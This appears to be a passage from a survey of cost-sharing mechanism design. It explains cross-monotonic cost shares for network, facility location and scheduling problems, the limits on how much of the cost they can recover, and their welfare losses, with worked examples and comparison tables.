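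Brooks and Du (2023) propose a mechanism for a planner who knows only that the good is worth much more than it costs. The players submit bids, the total determines how much the group spends on the good, and each player pays in proportion to their bid. If the planner knows a lower bound on the good's total value, the mechanism guarantees a certain level of welfare in every equilibrium, whatever the players know about each other. No other mechanism can guarantee more, and the guarantee approaches the entire possible surplus as the good's value grows. But a player's best bid depends on the other bids, so the mechanism is not strategy-proof.

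For cost sharing and many other problems, it is unclear how hard the best strategy-proof mechanism is to find when the planner knows the distribution. In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) asks whether an efficient algorithm can always find the deterministic mechanism with the highest expected welfare among those that are strategy-proof, balance the budget exactly and never leave a player worse off for taking part.

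## Building cross-monotonic shares for networks and facilities

The Shapley value collects the exact cost and never raises anyone's share when new players join, as long as costs are submodular. Costs often stop being submodular once the planner can choose between several routes or sites. Suppose the source and three players are at the corners of a square whose sides are links costing 1 each, with player 2 diagonally opposite the source. Connecting player 2 alone costs 2, and adding player 3 costs nothing because the planner can run the route through player 3. But connecting players 1 and 2 also costs 2, and adding player 3 to that group costs 1 more. The extra cost of player 3 rises from 0 to 1 as the group grows, so costs are not submodular.

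Shapley shares are not cross-monotonic on this square. Player 1 pays 0.5 when served with player 2 and about 0.83 once player 3 joins. Players 1 and 2 then pay about 2.17 in total for a connection they could build on their own for 2, so the shares are also outside the core.

For problems like this, computer scientists have taken cross-monotonic shares from algorithms in which players pay over time until their payments have bought them a connection. In the simplest case, the spanning tree, the payments add up to exactly the cost of the tree.

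### Spanning trees

In a *minimum spanning tree* problem, every two points have a link with a known cost, and the planner joins the served players to the source with the cheapest set of links between those points. Jain and Vazirani divide the cost as follows:

1. At time 0, each player forms a group of one.
2. Every group that has not reached the source pays at a rate of 1 per unit of time, and its members split the payment equally.
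3. At time t, every link that costs t becomes available. The groups at its two ends merge, and a group that merges with the source stops paying.

Suppose two players are each at distance 2 from the source and 1 from each other, and a link costs as much as its length. Each player pays at rate 1 until time 1, when they merge, and then at rate 1/2 until time 2, when they reach the source. Each pays 1.5, and the total of 3 is the cost of the two links in the tree. Either player alone would pay at rate 1 until time 2, for a total of 2.

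Leonardi and Schäfer (2004), in *Cross-Monotonic Cost Sharing Methods for Connected Facility Location Games*, write the share as an integral:

ξ(i, S) = ∫₀^∞ β_i(t) dt,

where β_i(t) is 1 divided by the number of players in i's group at time t, or 0 once the group has reached the source.

The shares add up to the cost of the tree. At time t, the players' combined payment rate equals the number of groups that have not reached the source, and the cheapest tree contains exactly one link costing more than t for each of those groups. Each link of the tree therefore accounts for a payment rate of 1 from time 0 until the time equal to its cost, so the payments for each link add up to its cost.

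When a newcomer joins, every player's group is at least as large at each moment as it would be without the newcomer, and it reaches the source no later. Each player therefore pays at the same or a lower rate, for no longer, so no share rises. In the earlier network where a link to the source costs 9 and a link between players costs 5, one player pays 9, two pay 7 each and three pay about 6.33 each. On the square, the three players pay 1 each.

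### Steiner trees

The cheapest network may run through a junction with no served player, and a *Steiner tree* can use such extra points. Suppose the source and three players are each 1 away from an empty junction and therefore 2 away from each other. The cheapest Steiner tree runs through the junction and costs 4, while the cheapest spanning tree costs 6. The spanning-tree method charges each player 2, for a total of 6. The players could build the Steiner tree themselves for 4, so these shares are outside the core.

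Finding the cheapest Steiner tree is computationally hard in general. Jain and Vazirani's solution amounts to building the cheapest spanning tree and charging each player half of their spanning-tree share. The cheapest spanning tree costs at most twice as much as the cheapest Steiner tree, because a walk all the way around the Steiner tree uses each link twice and visits every player, and linking the players directly in the order of the walk costs no more than the walk. The halved shares therefore add up to no more than the cost of the cheapest Steiner tree, and they cover exactly half the cost of the network the planner builds. In the example, each player pays 1, and someone outside the group pays the remaining 3.

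### Steiner forests

In a *Steiner forest* problem, each player wants to connect two points of their own, such as two offices, instead of connecting to a common source. Players whose routes overlap can share links. A standard algorithm by Agrawal, Klein and Ravi starts with a group around each point. The groups spread outwards at a rate of 1 and merge when they meet, so groups around two points that are 6 apart meet at time 3. Each group costs 1 per unit of time while it grows, and it stops growing when no player needs it to.

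If players stop paying once they are connected, a newcomer can raise someone else's share. Suppose cable along a straight road costs 1 per kilometre, and players 1 and 2 both have an office at point X. Player 1 wants to connect X to a point 6 km west, and player 2 wants to connect X to a point 10 km east. They split the cost of the group around X equally until time 3, when player 1 is connected. Player 2 then pays that cost alone until time 5. In total, player 2 pays 1.5 + 2 at X and 5 at the eastern end, or 8.5.

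Now player 3 joins and wants to connect two points that are 2 km and 4 km west of X. Neighbouring points on the western side are now 2 km apart, so all four merge at time 1, and players 1 and 3 stop paying. Player 2 pays 0.5 at X until time 1, then 4 there alone, and 5 at the eastern end, for a total of 9.5. Player 3's arrival raises player 2's share by 1, because player 1 gets connected sooner and stops sharing the payments at X.

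Könemann, Leonardi and Schäfer, in *A Group-Strategyproof Mechanism for Steiner Forests*, avoid this by fixing in advance how long each player pays. Player i stays active until time d_i, which is half the length of the shortest path between i's two points. That is when the points would meet if nobody else took part. Player i keeps paying until then, even if the others' links have already connected the two points. A group grows as long as it contains an active point, and its active points split the cost equally. If s and t are player i's two points, the share is

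ξ(i, S) = ∫₀^{d_i} [1/a_s(τ) + 1/a_t(τ)] dτ,

where a_s(τ) and a_t(τ) are the numbers of active points at time τ in the groups that contain s and t.

In the example, player 1 now stays active until time 3 whether or not player 3 takes part. With player 3 present, player 2 pays 0.5 at X up to time 1. From time 1 to time 3, player 2 pays a third of the group's cost, because both of player 1's points are in the same group. From time 3 to time 5, player 2 pays the whole cost. Including the 5 at the eastern end, player 2 pays about 8.17 in total, less than the 8.5 it pays without player 3.

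The proof of cross-monotonicity compares the process with and without a newcomer. Any group that grows without the newcomer contains an active point. That point is also active when the newcomer takes part, so the group around it grows then too. At every moment, therefore, each group that forms without the newcomer lies inside a group that forms with the newcomer. With the newcomer, each point splits its payment with at least as many others for the same length of time, so its share cannot rise.

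It is harder to show that the players never pay more than the cheapest forest costs, since they keep paying for connections they already have. Könemann, Leonardi and colleagues give an argument in *From Primal-Dual to Cost Shares and Back* that we can follow for a single tree of the cheapest forest. Let P be the path in this tree between the two points of the player who stays active longest.

1. Count each link on P at half its length and every other link at its full length.
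2. Assign each growing group to the longest-active player with a point in it. If that is not the player with path P, the group contains neither end of P. It must then be spreading along a link outside P, or along P in two directions. Either way it uses up at least 1 unit of counted length per unit of time.
3. A group assigned to the player with path P may use up less. If it contains one end of P, it still spreads along P and is short by at most 1/2. If it contains both ends, it is short by at most 1.
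4. The total shortfall is therefore at most 1/2 per unit of time for each end of P. Over the player's active time d, this makes at most d, which is no more than half the length of P. That is the length we left out in the first step.

The shares assigned to the tree therefore total at most its cost. The planner can build a forest that costs at most twice the total of the shares, so the scheme recovers at least half the cost. On the road, the three players pay 13 towards cable costing 16. In their original version, Könemann, Leonardi and Schäfer charge twice these shares. The doubled shares always cover the cost but can total twice the cost of the cheapest forest.

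### Facility location and ghost payments

In a *facility location* problem, the planner chooses which of several sites to open. The cost of serving a group is the cost of opening the sites plus the distance from each member to the nearest open site. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 are at kilometres 0, 1 and 3 of a straight road. The possible sites are F at kilometre 0 and G at kilometre 2. Each costs 2 to open, and distance costs 1 per kilometre.

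Serving player 2 alone costs 3, and adding player 3 costs only 1 more because both can use G. Serving players 1 and 2 also costs 3 because they can share F, but adding player 3 then costs another 3, either to open G as well or to cover the distance to F. The costs are therefore not submodular.

A clock can again determine the shares, with each player's payment rising at a rate of 1. Once the payment exceeds the player's distance to a site, the excess counts towards opening that site. If only players 2 and 3 take part, both start contributing to G at time 1. They cover its cost at time 2, so each pays 2.

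If players stop contributing when they have a site to use, cross-monotonicity fails here too. When player 1 joins, players 1 and 2 finish paying for F at time 1.5, having contributed 1.5 and 0.5. Player 2 then stops, so player 3 has to finish paying for G alone and pays 2.5 instead of 2, although player 1 has no use for G.

Martin Pál and Éva Tardos solved this problem in 2003. In their method, a player who has stopped paying keeps making "ghost" contributions to the other sites. These count towards filling a site, but nobody pays them. Player 2's ghost contribution helps fill G by time 2, so player 3 pays 2 whether or not player 1 takes part.

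As Roughgarden and Sundararajan restate the method, site q with opening cost f_q is full at the time t_q that satisfies

Σ_{i∈S} max(0, t_q − c(i, q)) = f_q,

where c(i, q) is the distance from player i to site q. A player pays until a full site is within reach, which gives the share

ξ(i, S) = min_q max(t_q, c(i, q)).

Adding a player never decreases the sum, so no site fills later and no share rises. Without the ghost contributions, t_q would also depend on when other players stopped paying, and a new player can make them stop earlier.

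Together, the players never pay more than the cheapest solution costs. Each player i who uses site q in that solution pays at most max(t_q, c(i, q)), which is the player's distance to q plus their contribution to its opening cost f_q. These contributions add up to at most f_q, so the players who use q together pay at most f_q plus their distances to it.

Since the ghost contributions bring in no money, the planner cannot afford to open every full site. Pál and Tardos go through the sites in the order they fill, opening site q only if no open site is within distance 2t_q. On the road, F opens at time 1.5. G fills at time 2, but F is 2 km away, so G stays closed and player 3 uses F. This solution costs 6, and the players pay 1.5, 1.5 and 2, for a total of 5.

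The scheme always recovers at least 1/3 of the cost. Leonardi and Schäfer use the same steps for a more general problem:

1. No player contributes to two open sites. If someone contributed to both p and q, and q filled later, each site would be within t_q of that player. The sites would then be at most 2t_q apart, and q would not have opened.
2. For each contributor to an open site p, the distance to p plus the contribution equals t_p. If every contributor paid t_p, they would cover both the cost of opening p and their distances to it.
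3. Suppose a player's share is x. Then some full site q is within x of the player, and it filled by time x. Either q is open or there is an open site within 2x of q, so the player is within 3x of an open site.
4. A contributor to p pays at least t_p/3. If t_p were more than 3x, the open site from step 3 would be less than 2t_p from p. It filled before p did, so p would not have opened.
5. A player who contributes to no open site adds only a distance to the cost, and by step 3 this distance is at most 3x.

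Every player therefore pays at least a third of the cost assigned to them in the argument. Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni proved that no cross-monotonic scheme can guarantee recovering more than 1/3 of the cost for facility location. The limit for Steiner trees and forests is 1/2.

### Rent-or-buy networks

In a *rent-or-buy* network, every player needs a route to a common source. The planner can rent a link at 1 per kilometre for each player who uses it, or buy it at M per kilometre for any number of players. When M is 1, this is the Steiner tree problem. For larger M, the planner should buy the links near the source that many players use and rent those that few use.

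Pál and Tardos extended their ghost method to this problem. Each player's reach grows with time, and a meeting point opens wherever M players can reach the same point. The open points then grow towards each other and the source, as in the Steiner tree method. The resulting shares recover at least 1/15 of the cost.

Leonardi and Schäfer raised the fraction to about 1/4 with a randomized method. The planner marks each player with probability 1/M and buys a spanning tree that connects the marked players to the source. Everyone else rents a route to the nearest point among the marked players and the source. A marked player owes M times their spanning-tree share, and an unmarked player owes the rent. Each player's share is a quarter of what they owe on average over all possible markings.

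For example, suppose M is 2 and two players are at the same spot, 1 km from the source. A player alone owes 2 if marked and 1 if not, or 1.5 on average. If both take part, player 1 owes:

- 1 if both players are marked,
- 2 if only player 1 is marked,
- 0 if only player 2 is marked,
- 1 if neither is marked.

These cases are equally likely, so the average is 1. When player 2 joins, player 1's share falls from 0.375 to 0.25.

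The scheme is cross-monotonic because, for each marking, adding a player never raises another player's share. If the newcomer is marked, the tree shares of the other marked players cannot rise, and the unmarked players may have a shorter distance to cover. If the newcomer is unmarked, nothing changes for the others. On average, the network costs at most four times as much as the cheapest one, so a quarter of that average never exceeds the lowest possible cost.

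These shares always collect exactly a quarter of the average cost, whereas the 1/3 for facility location is a minimum. In the example, the cheapest network for two players costs 2, and the random method also spends 2 on average, but the players pay only 0.5 in total. Leonardi and Schäfer also did not find a fast way to calculate the shares. Gupta, Srinivasan and Tardos (2008), in *Cost-Sharing Mechanisms for Network Design*, independently developed a similar method. They replaced the random choices with a fast deterministic procedure, which recovers slightly less, about 2/9 of the cost.

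The guarantees weaken further for more realistic networks. Leonardi and Schäfer recover 1/30 of the cost when the meeting points can only be at certain sites and cost money to open. In *Pricing Tree Access Networks with Connected Backbones*, Goyal, Gupta and colleagues study companies that each want to connect several offices. The provider can combine private links for each company with a shared backbone that costs M times as much per kilometre. The paper's cost shares recover at least 1/41 of the cost but can total as much as twice the cost of the cheapest network. Halving them to rule out overcharging would reduce the guarantee to 1/82, so an outside sponsor would have to be ready to pay almost the whole cost.

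### How much welfare these mechanisms lose

A scheme's summability also measures the welfare loss for these problems. It compares the shares that players face when joining one at a time with the total cost. Roughgarden and Sundararajan showed that the loss for Steiner trees can grow as the square of the logarithm of the number of players, while the Shapley mechanism's loss for submodular costs grows only as the logarithm.

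We can see where the square comes from by considering a single cable that runs 1 km from the source and costs 1. Suppose 32 players stand at the far end and join one at a time. Under the spanning-tree method they face shares of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to about 4.06. Another 32 players then join at the midpoint, 0.5 km from the source, so their shares add up to half as much, about 2.03. Then 32 players join at each of the two quarter points, and the shares of these 64 players also add up to about 2.03.

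Each further round halves the gaps and doubles the number of groups, so it adds the same amount. After five such rounds, the shares offered to 1,024 players total about 14.2. If each player's value is just below their share on joining, everybody drops out of the Moulin mechanism, and the players lose a surplus of about 13.2 on a cable that costs 1. Under the Shapley value, the shares would total at most 7.5. The squared logarithm arises because the sum within each group grows as the logarithm of the group's size, and the number of rounds also grows as a logarithm.

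On a single cable, the planner could avoid this loss by using the Shapley value, since the costs are submodular. Roughgarden and Sundararajan proved that no Moulin mechanism that recovers a fixed fraction of the cost can avoid it on every network. They replace each link with many parallel routes of the same length and place a group of players halfway along each route. Serving every group requires separate links to each, so the scheme must charge some groups a substantial part of the cost of their links. By cross-monotonicity, the members of such a group face shares at least as high when the groups on the parallel routes are absent. But then serving the group adds nothing to the cost, because the planner can run the cable along its route.

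Facility location does not have this problem. Roughgarden and Sundararajan showed that the sum of the shares under Pál and Tardos's scheme is largest, relative to the cost, when there is only one site, and is then at most H_k times the cost. H_k is again the harmonic number for the k players in the efficient set.

For a while, the Steiner forest mechanism was the only known Moulin mechanism with good cost recovery but no known bound on its welfare loss. Chawla, Roughgarden and Sundararajan then bounded the loss, and according to Gupta (2015) their bound is of the same order as the one for Steiner trees.

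| Problem | Scheme | Fraction of the cost recovered | Social cost compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular costs | Shapley value | 1 | At most H_k times |
| Facility location | Pál and Tardos | At least 1/3 | At most H_k + 3 times |
| Steiner tree | Jain and Vazirani | 1/2 | Order of (log k)² |
| Steiner forest | Könemann, Leonardi and Schäfer | At least 1/2 | Order of (log k)² |
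| Rent-or-buy | Leonardi and Schäfer; Gupta and colleagues | About 1/4 | Order of (log k)² |

### Sharing trucks

Zhang and colleagues designed their mechanism for shared trucks with California's flower growers in mind. Most of these growers ship separately at high rates, while their South American competitors combine their flowers into full truckloads in Miami. An earlier study estimated that a shared shipping centre in Oxnard, California, would cut the growers' transport costs by 35%, or $20 million a year, if all of them used it.

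In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a truck holds 4,000 cubic feet. A load of up to 2,000 cubic feet costs $3 per cubic foot, and a larger load costs a flat $6,000, the price of a whole truck. The suppliers instead share a smoothed cost of $2 per cubic foot for the first 2,000 cubic feet and $1 for each additional cubic foot. With these numbers, the smoothed cost is always at least two-thirds of the actual cost. Its average per cubic foot never rises with volume, so dividing the smoothed cost in proportion to volume is cross-monotonic.

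In the earlier example with three suppliers, proportional shares drove the largest one away, and ignoring part of its volume brought it back. Cross-monotonicity limits how much the centre can discount the part of a shipment above a threshold. If the discount is too large, a large newcomer adds more to the cost than it pays, and the other suppliers' shares rise. With room for 20 trucks and a threshold of 2,000 cubic feet, the centre must count at least 97.5% of the volume above the threshold, so large suppliers get almost no discount.

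Zhang and colleagues tested the mechanism on randomly generated shipments from 3 to 15 suppliers, assuming that each supplier values the service at exactly what it would save on direct shipping. When the destination was too close for sharing to be worthwhile, no suppliers joined, which was the efficient outcome. At longer distances, the centre recovered between 69% and 83% of its costs on average, depending on the setting. When the mechanism did not achieve the lowest possible social cost, its social cost was 1.3% to 9.5% higher on average. This gap was generally smaller with more suppliers, and it shrank with distance once sharing was clearly worthwhile.

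When all the shipments fit into one truck, the centre can both recover its costs and attract large suppliers. It can charge the exact cost and ignore all volume above the threshold, and the shares remain cross-monotonic. If it also sets the threshold at the smallest volume for which suppliers themselves pay for a whole truck, either everyone joins or nobody does, and the outcome is always efficient. The flower growers' shipments may usually fit into one truck. In 2010 data from many of the growers, their combined daily shipments to a single destination came to less than one truckload in more than 95% of cases.

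## How much of the cost cross-monotonic shares can recover

The limits of 1/3 for facility location and 1/2 for Steiner trees hold however long the planner takes to calculate the shares. In *Limitations of cross-monotonic cost-sharing schemes*, Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni (2008) developed a general method for proving such limits. The limits apply to every Moulin mechanism, though some other group-strategy-proof mechanisms can exceed them.

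The method is to find a large group that is expensive to serve but whose members could each belong to a small group that is cheap to serve. A player's share in the large group cannot exceed their share in the small one, so the large group's shares do not cover its cost.

### Edge cover

In the *edge cover* problem, the players are points in a network, and the planner buys links at a cost of 1 each so that every served player is at the end of at least one link. The car example is an edge cover problem, because a car with one seat for an a and one for a b acts as a link between them. Cross-monotonic shares can guarantee 3/4 of the cost in that example, but this fraction falls towards 1/2 in larger networks.

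Suppose there are n a's and n b's, with a possible link between every a and every b. Take any cross-monotonic scheme whose shares never exceed the cost. Choose a player v at random from the 2n players, and serve v together with all n players on the other side.

1. Serving this group costs n, because no link reaches two players on the same side.
2. Player v pays at most 1, the cost of serving v alone.
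3. Each player u on the other side pays at most what u would pay if the planner served only u and v. One link is enough for that pair, so u and v would pay at most 1 together.
4. Since v is equally likely to be any of the 2n players, u and v are equally likely to be either end of their link. On average, u's share in the pair is therefore at most 1/2.
5. The n players on the other side therefore pay at most n/2 on average, and the whole group pays at most 1 + n/2.

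For at least one choice of v, the group pays no more than this average. The shares then recover at most 1/2 + 1/n of the cost, so no scheme can guarantee more than half the cost for every network. For a given n, we can tighten the limit to (n + 1)/(2n), because v pays at most 1/2 on average by the same argument as in step 4. This limit is 3/4 when n is 2, as in the car example.

The random choice matters because a single scheme can recover the cost well when one side is larger and poorly when the other is. For example, a scheme could charge each a 1, and charge each b nothing if an a is present and 1 otherwise. This scheme is cross-monotonic and recovers the full cost of serving one b with n a's, but it collects only 1 of the cost n of serving one a with n b's.

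Charging every player 1/2, whoever else gets the service, reaches the limit. Each link serves at most two players, so the shares never exceed the cost. The planner needs at most one link per player, so the shares recover at least half the cost.

### What core shares can recover

Core shares can recover more than 1/2 of the cost. *Computing with Strategic Agents* (Immorlica, 2005) describes a scheme that joins as many served players as possible in linked pairs. Each paired player pays 1/3 and each of the others pays 2/3. The cheapest solution uses one link for each pair and one for each remaining player, so the shares recover 2/3 of the cost.

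No group would want to leave, as Mirrokni (2005) explains in *Approximation Algorithms for Distributed and Selfish Agents*. Two unpaired players never have a possible link between them, because the planner would otherwise have paired them. The players at the two ends of any possible link therefore pay at most 1 in total, so no group pays more than the cost of the links it would need on its own.

These shares are not cross-monotonic. If the planner serves one a and one b, each pays 1/3. If a second a joins, only one of the a's can be paired with the b. The other pays 2/3, but would pay only 1/3 if the paired a left.

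Linear programming gives the exact limit for core shares by supposing that the planner could buy fractions of a link or a taxi. In the taxi example, half a taxi for each of the three pairs would give everybody a full seat at a cost of 3/2, which is also the most that core shares can collect from the three players. Immorlica and Sabharwal show that the two amounts are always equal in a broad class of covering problems. In the worst case, the fraction of the cost that core shares can recover is therefore the cost of the cheapest fractional solution divided by the actual cost.

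The taxi example is an edge cover problem with three players, any two of whom can be linked. Core shares therefore cannot always recover more than 3/4 of the cost in edge cover problems.

The gap between core shares and cross-monotonic shares is larger in the network of a's and b's. As in the car example, core shares can recover the full cost by charging the lone player nothing and everyone else 1, whichever side the lone player is on, but cross-monotonicity rules this out.

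### Set cover

In the *set cover* problem, each available package costs 1 and serves a particular set of players. The cost of serving a group is the smallest number of packages that together serve all its members. Edge cover is the case in which every package serves two players.

Suppose there are n teams of n players, and a package for every way of choosing one player from each team. The players served are all the members of one random team and one random player from each other team.

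- The cost is n, because no package includes two members of the same team.
- The n − 1 players from the other teams would fit into one package, so together they pay at most 1.
- Each member of the full team would also fit into one package with those n − 1 players. This smaller group has one player from each team and would pay at most 1. Any of its n players is equally likely to be the one from the full team, so that player pays at most 1/n on average.

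The full team therefore pays at most 1 on average and the whole group at most 2. With 100 teams, 199 players would pay at most 2 towards a cost of 100. In general, a cross-monotonic scheme cannot guarantee more than about 4/n of the cost of serving n players. The planner never needs more than one package per player, so a scheme that splits a total charge of 1 equally among the players recovers at least 1/n of the cost. The limit is therefore exact up to a constant factor.

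Here too, core shares could recover the full cost by charging each member of the full team 1 and everyone else nothing. Over all set cover problems with n players, core shares can recover about 1/ln n of the cost. For 199 players, this is about 19%, compared with about 2% for cross-monotonic shares.

The bound improves if packages are small. If no package serves more than k players, the planner can recover at least 1/k of the cost by charging everyone 1/k. The same proof with k teams shows that no cross-monotonic scheme can guarantee more.

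The result also holds for fractional set cover. Buying fractions of packages does not reduce the cost in this example, since each package includes only one member of the full team. Mirrokni notes that a scheme that recovered a constant fraction of the fractional cost would also have given good schemes for facility location and several network problems. Since no such scheme exists, designers need to use the particular structure of each problem, such as the distances in facility location.

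### Facility location

The proof for facility location uses k teams of m players. For every way of choosing one player from each team, there is a possible site at distance 1 from the chosen players and distance 3 from everyone else. Opening a site costs 3. The planner again serves all members of one random team and one random player from each of the other k − 1 teams.

A single site can be close to all k − 1 players from the other teams but to only one member of the full team. If the planner opens just that site, the cost is

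3 + k + 3(m − 1) = 3m + k.

The terms are the site's opening cost, the distances of the k players close to it, and the distances of the other m − 1 members of the full team. Opening another site costs 3 but saves only 2, because it brings just one more member of the full team close. Opening one site is therefore cheapest, and each additional member of the full team adds 3 to the cost.

The players pay much less:

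- The k − 1 players from the other teams could share a site for 3 + (k − 1), so together they pay at most k + 2.
- Each member of the full team could share a site with those k − 1 players. Serving this group of k would cost k + 3. Any of the k is equally likely to be the member of the full team, so that player pays at most (k + 3)/k on average.

The total is therefore at most m(k + 3)/k + k + 2 on average. With 100 teams of 10,000 players, the players pay at most 10,402 towards a cost of 30,100, or about 35%. As k grows and m grows faster, this maximum fraction approaches 1/3, because each member of the full team pays about 1 and adds 3 to the cost. Pál and Tardos's scheme guarantees 1/3, so that is the best possible guarantee. According to Immorlica, core shares cannot guarantee more than 1/1.463 of the cost, or about 68%.

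### Steiner trees

Immorlica and colleagues left open whether Steiner trees have a similar limit. The only upper bound known then was 8/9, which came from the core. Könemann and colleagues settled the question by adding a source to the facility location example and linking the source to each site at cost 3.

Connecting one player from each team costs k + 3, as before. Every further member of the full team adds only 2, because the planner can connect that player to a nearby site and that site to one of the players already connected. The total cost is therefore 2m + k + 1, while the limit on what the players pay is still m(k + 3)/k + k + 2. If m = k², the fraction recovered is at most

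(k² + 4k + 2) / (2k² + k + 1),

which approaches 1/2 as k grows. With 100 teams of 10,000 players, it is about 52%.

Könemann and colleagues average any given scheme over all ways of swapping players within their teams, instead of choosing the players at random. Players in the same team then pay the same in equivalent groups. They can therefore find one team whose members each pay at most (k + 3)/k. The limit also applies to Steiner forests, since a Steiner tree is a Steiner forest in which all players want to connect to the same point.

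### Vertex cover

In the *vertex cover* problem, the players are the links of a network, and the planner chooses points so that every served link has a chosen point on at least one end. For example, suppose the residents of each street want a security camera. A camera at a junction costs 1 and covers every street that meets there.

Core shares can recover half of the cost, but cross-monotonic shares recover much less. An example with three sets of junctions shows this, with m junctions in A, m² in B and m² in C. The planner serves every street between A and B, and one side street from each junction in B to its own junction in C.

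- The cost is m². Each side street needs a separate camera because no two side streets meet, and cameras at the junctions in B cover all the streets.
- Cameras at the m junctions in A would cover all the streets between A and B, so those streets pay at most m in total.
- Each side street meets m streets from A at its junction in B. A single camera could cover these m + 1 streets, so they would pay at most 1 on their own.

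For the averaging argument, we take a network with a street between every two junctions and assign the junctions to A, B and C at random. Each side street is then equally likely to be any of the m + 1 streets at its junction in B, so it pays at most 1/(m + 1) on average. All the streets together therefore pay at most m + m²/(m + 1) on average, which is less than 2m.

If m is 10, the 1,100 streets pay at most about 19 towards a cost of 100. In general, the number of players n is about m³, so the fraction recovered is at most about 2/n^(1/3). Core shares could recover the full cost in this example by charging each side street 1 and the other streets nothing.

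The best scheme that Immorlica gives counts the served streets that meet at each end of a player's street and charges the player 1 divided by the larger count. Adding players can only raise these counts, so no share rises. With n players, the shares recover at least 1/(2√n) of the cost. For a million players, this guarantees only 0.05%, while the upper bound is about 2%. The best possible fraction is unknown.

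The planner could raise the shares to cover the full cost, but this would cause large welfare losses. In the example with 1,100 streets, the shares would need to collect 100 instead of about 19. Some smaller group would then have to pay at least five times the cost of serving it alone. If only this group takes part and its members' values are just below their shares, they all decline, and the social cost is about five times the minimum. Georgiou and Swamy, in *Black-Box Reductions for Cost-Sharing Mechanism Design*, conclude that no Moulin mechanism that covers its cost can avoid this problem, which grows with the size of the network. They also note that designing good cost shares can be much harder than finding a cheap solution. For vertex cover, for example, a simple algorithm finds a solution that costs at most twice the minimum.

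### Scheduling jobs on machines

In a scheduling problem, each player has a job that takes a known time. Suppose there are m identical machines and the cost is the *makespan*, the time at which the last job finishes. If every job takes one hour, any m jobs finish within 1 hour, but m + 1 jobs take 2. Any m of the players pay at most 1 in total, so all m + 1 pay at most (m + 1)/m, which is a fraction (m + 1)/(2m) of the cost. With two machines, this is the taxi example.

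This limit follows from the core conditions alone, and cross-monotonic shares can reach it. In Bleischwitz and Monien's scheme, from *Fair Cost-Sharing Methods for Scheduling Jobs on Parallel Machines*, each player pays 1/m of the time their job takes when there are m machines. If the longest job takes longer than the average load per machine, the player with that job also pays the difference, or splits it with any players whose jobs are equally long. For example, if two machines process jobs of 1, 1 and 4 hours, the average load is 3. The players pay 0.5, 0.5 and 3, which covers the full cost of 4.

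The scheme can still lose a lot of welfare. Suppose there are 100 machines and 100 jobs that each take about an hour, with each job slightly longer than the one before. If the players join from the shortest job to the longest, each newcomer has the longest job so far and pays nearly all of the difference. Their shares on joining add up to about 50.5, although the total cost of all the jobs is only about 1. If the players' values are just below these shares, everyone drops out of the Moulin mechanism.

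Brenner and Schäfer solve this problem in *Cost Sharing Methods for Makespan and Completion Time Scheduling* by spreading the difference among all jobs longer than the average load. Each of these jobs contributes to the part of the difference up to its own length. In the example, each of the first j players then pays about 1/j, and the shares that players pay on joining add up to only about 5.2. The new scheme always collects the same total as the old one, so it recovers the same fraction of the cost.

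Bleischwitz and Monien showed that (m + 1)/(2m) is still the best possible fraction when the machines have different speeds, provided all the jobs are identical. If the jobs can differ as well, no cross-monotonic scheme can guarantee a constant fraction of the cost, although core shares still recover (m + 1)/(2m).

If the planner instead wants to minimise the sum of the finishing times, even core shares recover very little. When one machine processes n one-hour jobs, the finishing times are 1, 2, …, n, so the cost is n(n + 1)/2. Each player would pay 1 to be served alone, so the players together pay at most n, or 2/(n + 1) of the cost. For ten jobs, this is 10 out of 55. Charging each player the length of their own job always recovers at least this fraction, because the cheapest schedule runs the shortest jobs first. Cross-monotonicity therefore adds no further loss here. The loss arises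 because each new job delays others, which makes sharing the machine more expensive than having one each.

### Dividing gains instead of costs

Immorlica and colleagues' method also applies to players who divide a gain. The payoffs should add up to at least the gain, and nobody's payoff should fall when others join. If the payoffs exceed the gain, an outsider has to pay the difference.

In the car example, an a and a b save 1 by travelling together, so they must receive at least 1 between them. One b and n a's also save only 1, because only one a can share a car with the b. But if we choose the lone player at random from either side, as in the edge cover proof, the n players on the other side must together receive at least n/2 on average. The outsider may have to pay almost n/2 for a gain of 1.

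The same happens if the players own pipes that carry water through a single junction. One pipe into the junction and n pipes out can carry no more than one pipe in and one pipe out. Yet each such pair could carry this amount alone, so its owners must together receive the full value of doing so. Giving the lone pipe's owner the entire gain would satisfy the core conditions.

### Comparing the limits

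The table shows the fraction of the cost that cross-monotonic shares can guarantee to recover for each problem, where n is the number of players served and m is the number of machines.

| Problem | Best known cross-monotonic scheme | Upper limit for cross-monotonic shares | Core shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cover | 1/2 | 1/2 | Between 2/3 and 3/4 |
| Set cover | 1/n | About 4/n | About 1/ln n |
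| Vertex cover | 1/(2√n) | About 2/n^(1/3) | 1/2 |
| Facility location | 1/3 | 1/3 | At most 0.68 |
| Steiner tree and Steiner forest | 1/2 | 1/2 | At most 8/9 |
| Rent-or-buy network | About 1/4 | 1/2 | At most 8/9 |
| Makespan, identical machines | (m + 1)/(2m) | (m + 1)/(2m) | (m + 1)/(2m) |
| Makespan, machines of different speeds | No constant fraction | No constant fraction | (m + 1)/(2m) |
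| Sum of finishing times, one machine | 2/(n + 1) | 2/(n + 1) | 2/(n + 1) |

Steiner trees are a special case of rent-or-buy networks, so the upper bound for Steiner trees applies to both. The largest fraction of the cost that cross-monotonic shares can recover for rent-or-buy networks could be anywhere between about 1/4 and 1/2.

*Submodularity Gaps for Selected Network Design and Matching Problems* (2023) still gives the recoverable fraction of the cost as 1/3 for facility location and 1/2 for Steiner trees. Meanwhile, algorithms for finding low-cost solutions have improved. The best facility location algorithm the paper lists finds a solution costing at most 1.488 times the minimum, but the planner cannot simply turn it into cross-monotonic shares.

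## Strategy-proof cost sharing without cross-monotonic shares

Some strategy-proof mechanisms without cross-monotonic shares can recover more of the cost than cross-monotonic mechanisms can, depending on the costs and on how much protection against coalitions the planner wants.

### Submodular costs leave only Moulin mechanisms

In every group-strategy-proof mechanism, a player's payment depends only on which players get the service, a result Schoppmann credits to Moulin. Each such mechanism therefore has a cost-sharing scheme, and we can ask whether that scheme must be cross-monotonic.

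For submodular costs, Moulin proved that a group-strategy-proof mechanism essentially must use cross-monotonic shares if it meets the standing requirements and always collects exactly the cost. Moulin and Shenker restate his theorem as the converse of their own result. In their version, for any such mechanism there is a Moulin mechanism with cross-monotonic shares that gives every player the same net gain, whatever the players' values. The two mechanisms can differ only in how they treat indifferent players.

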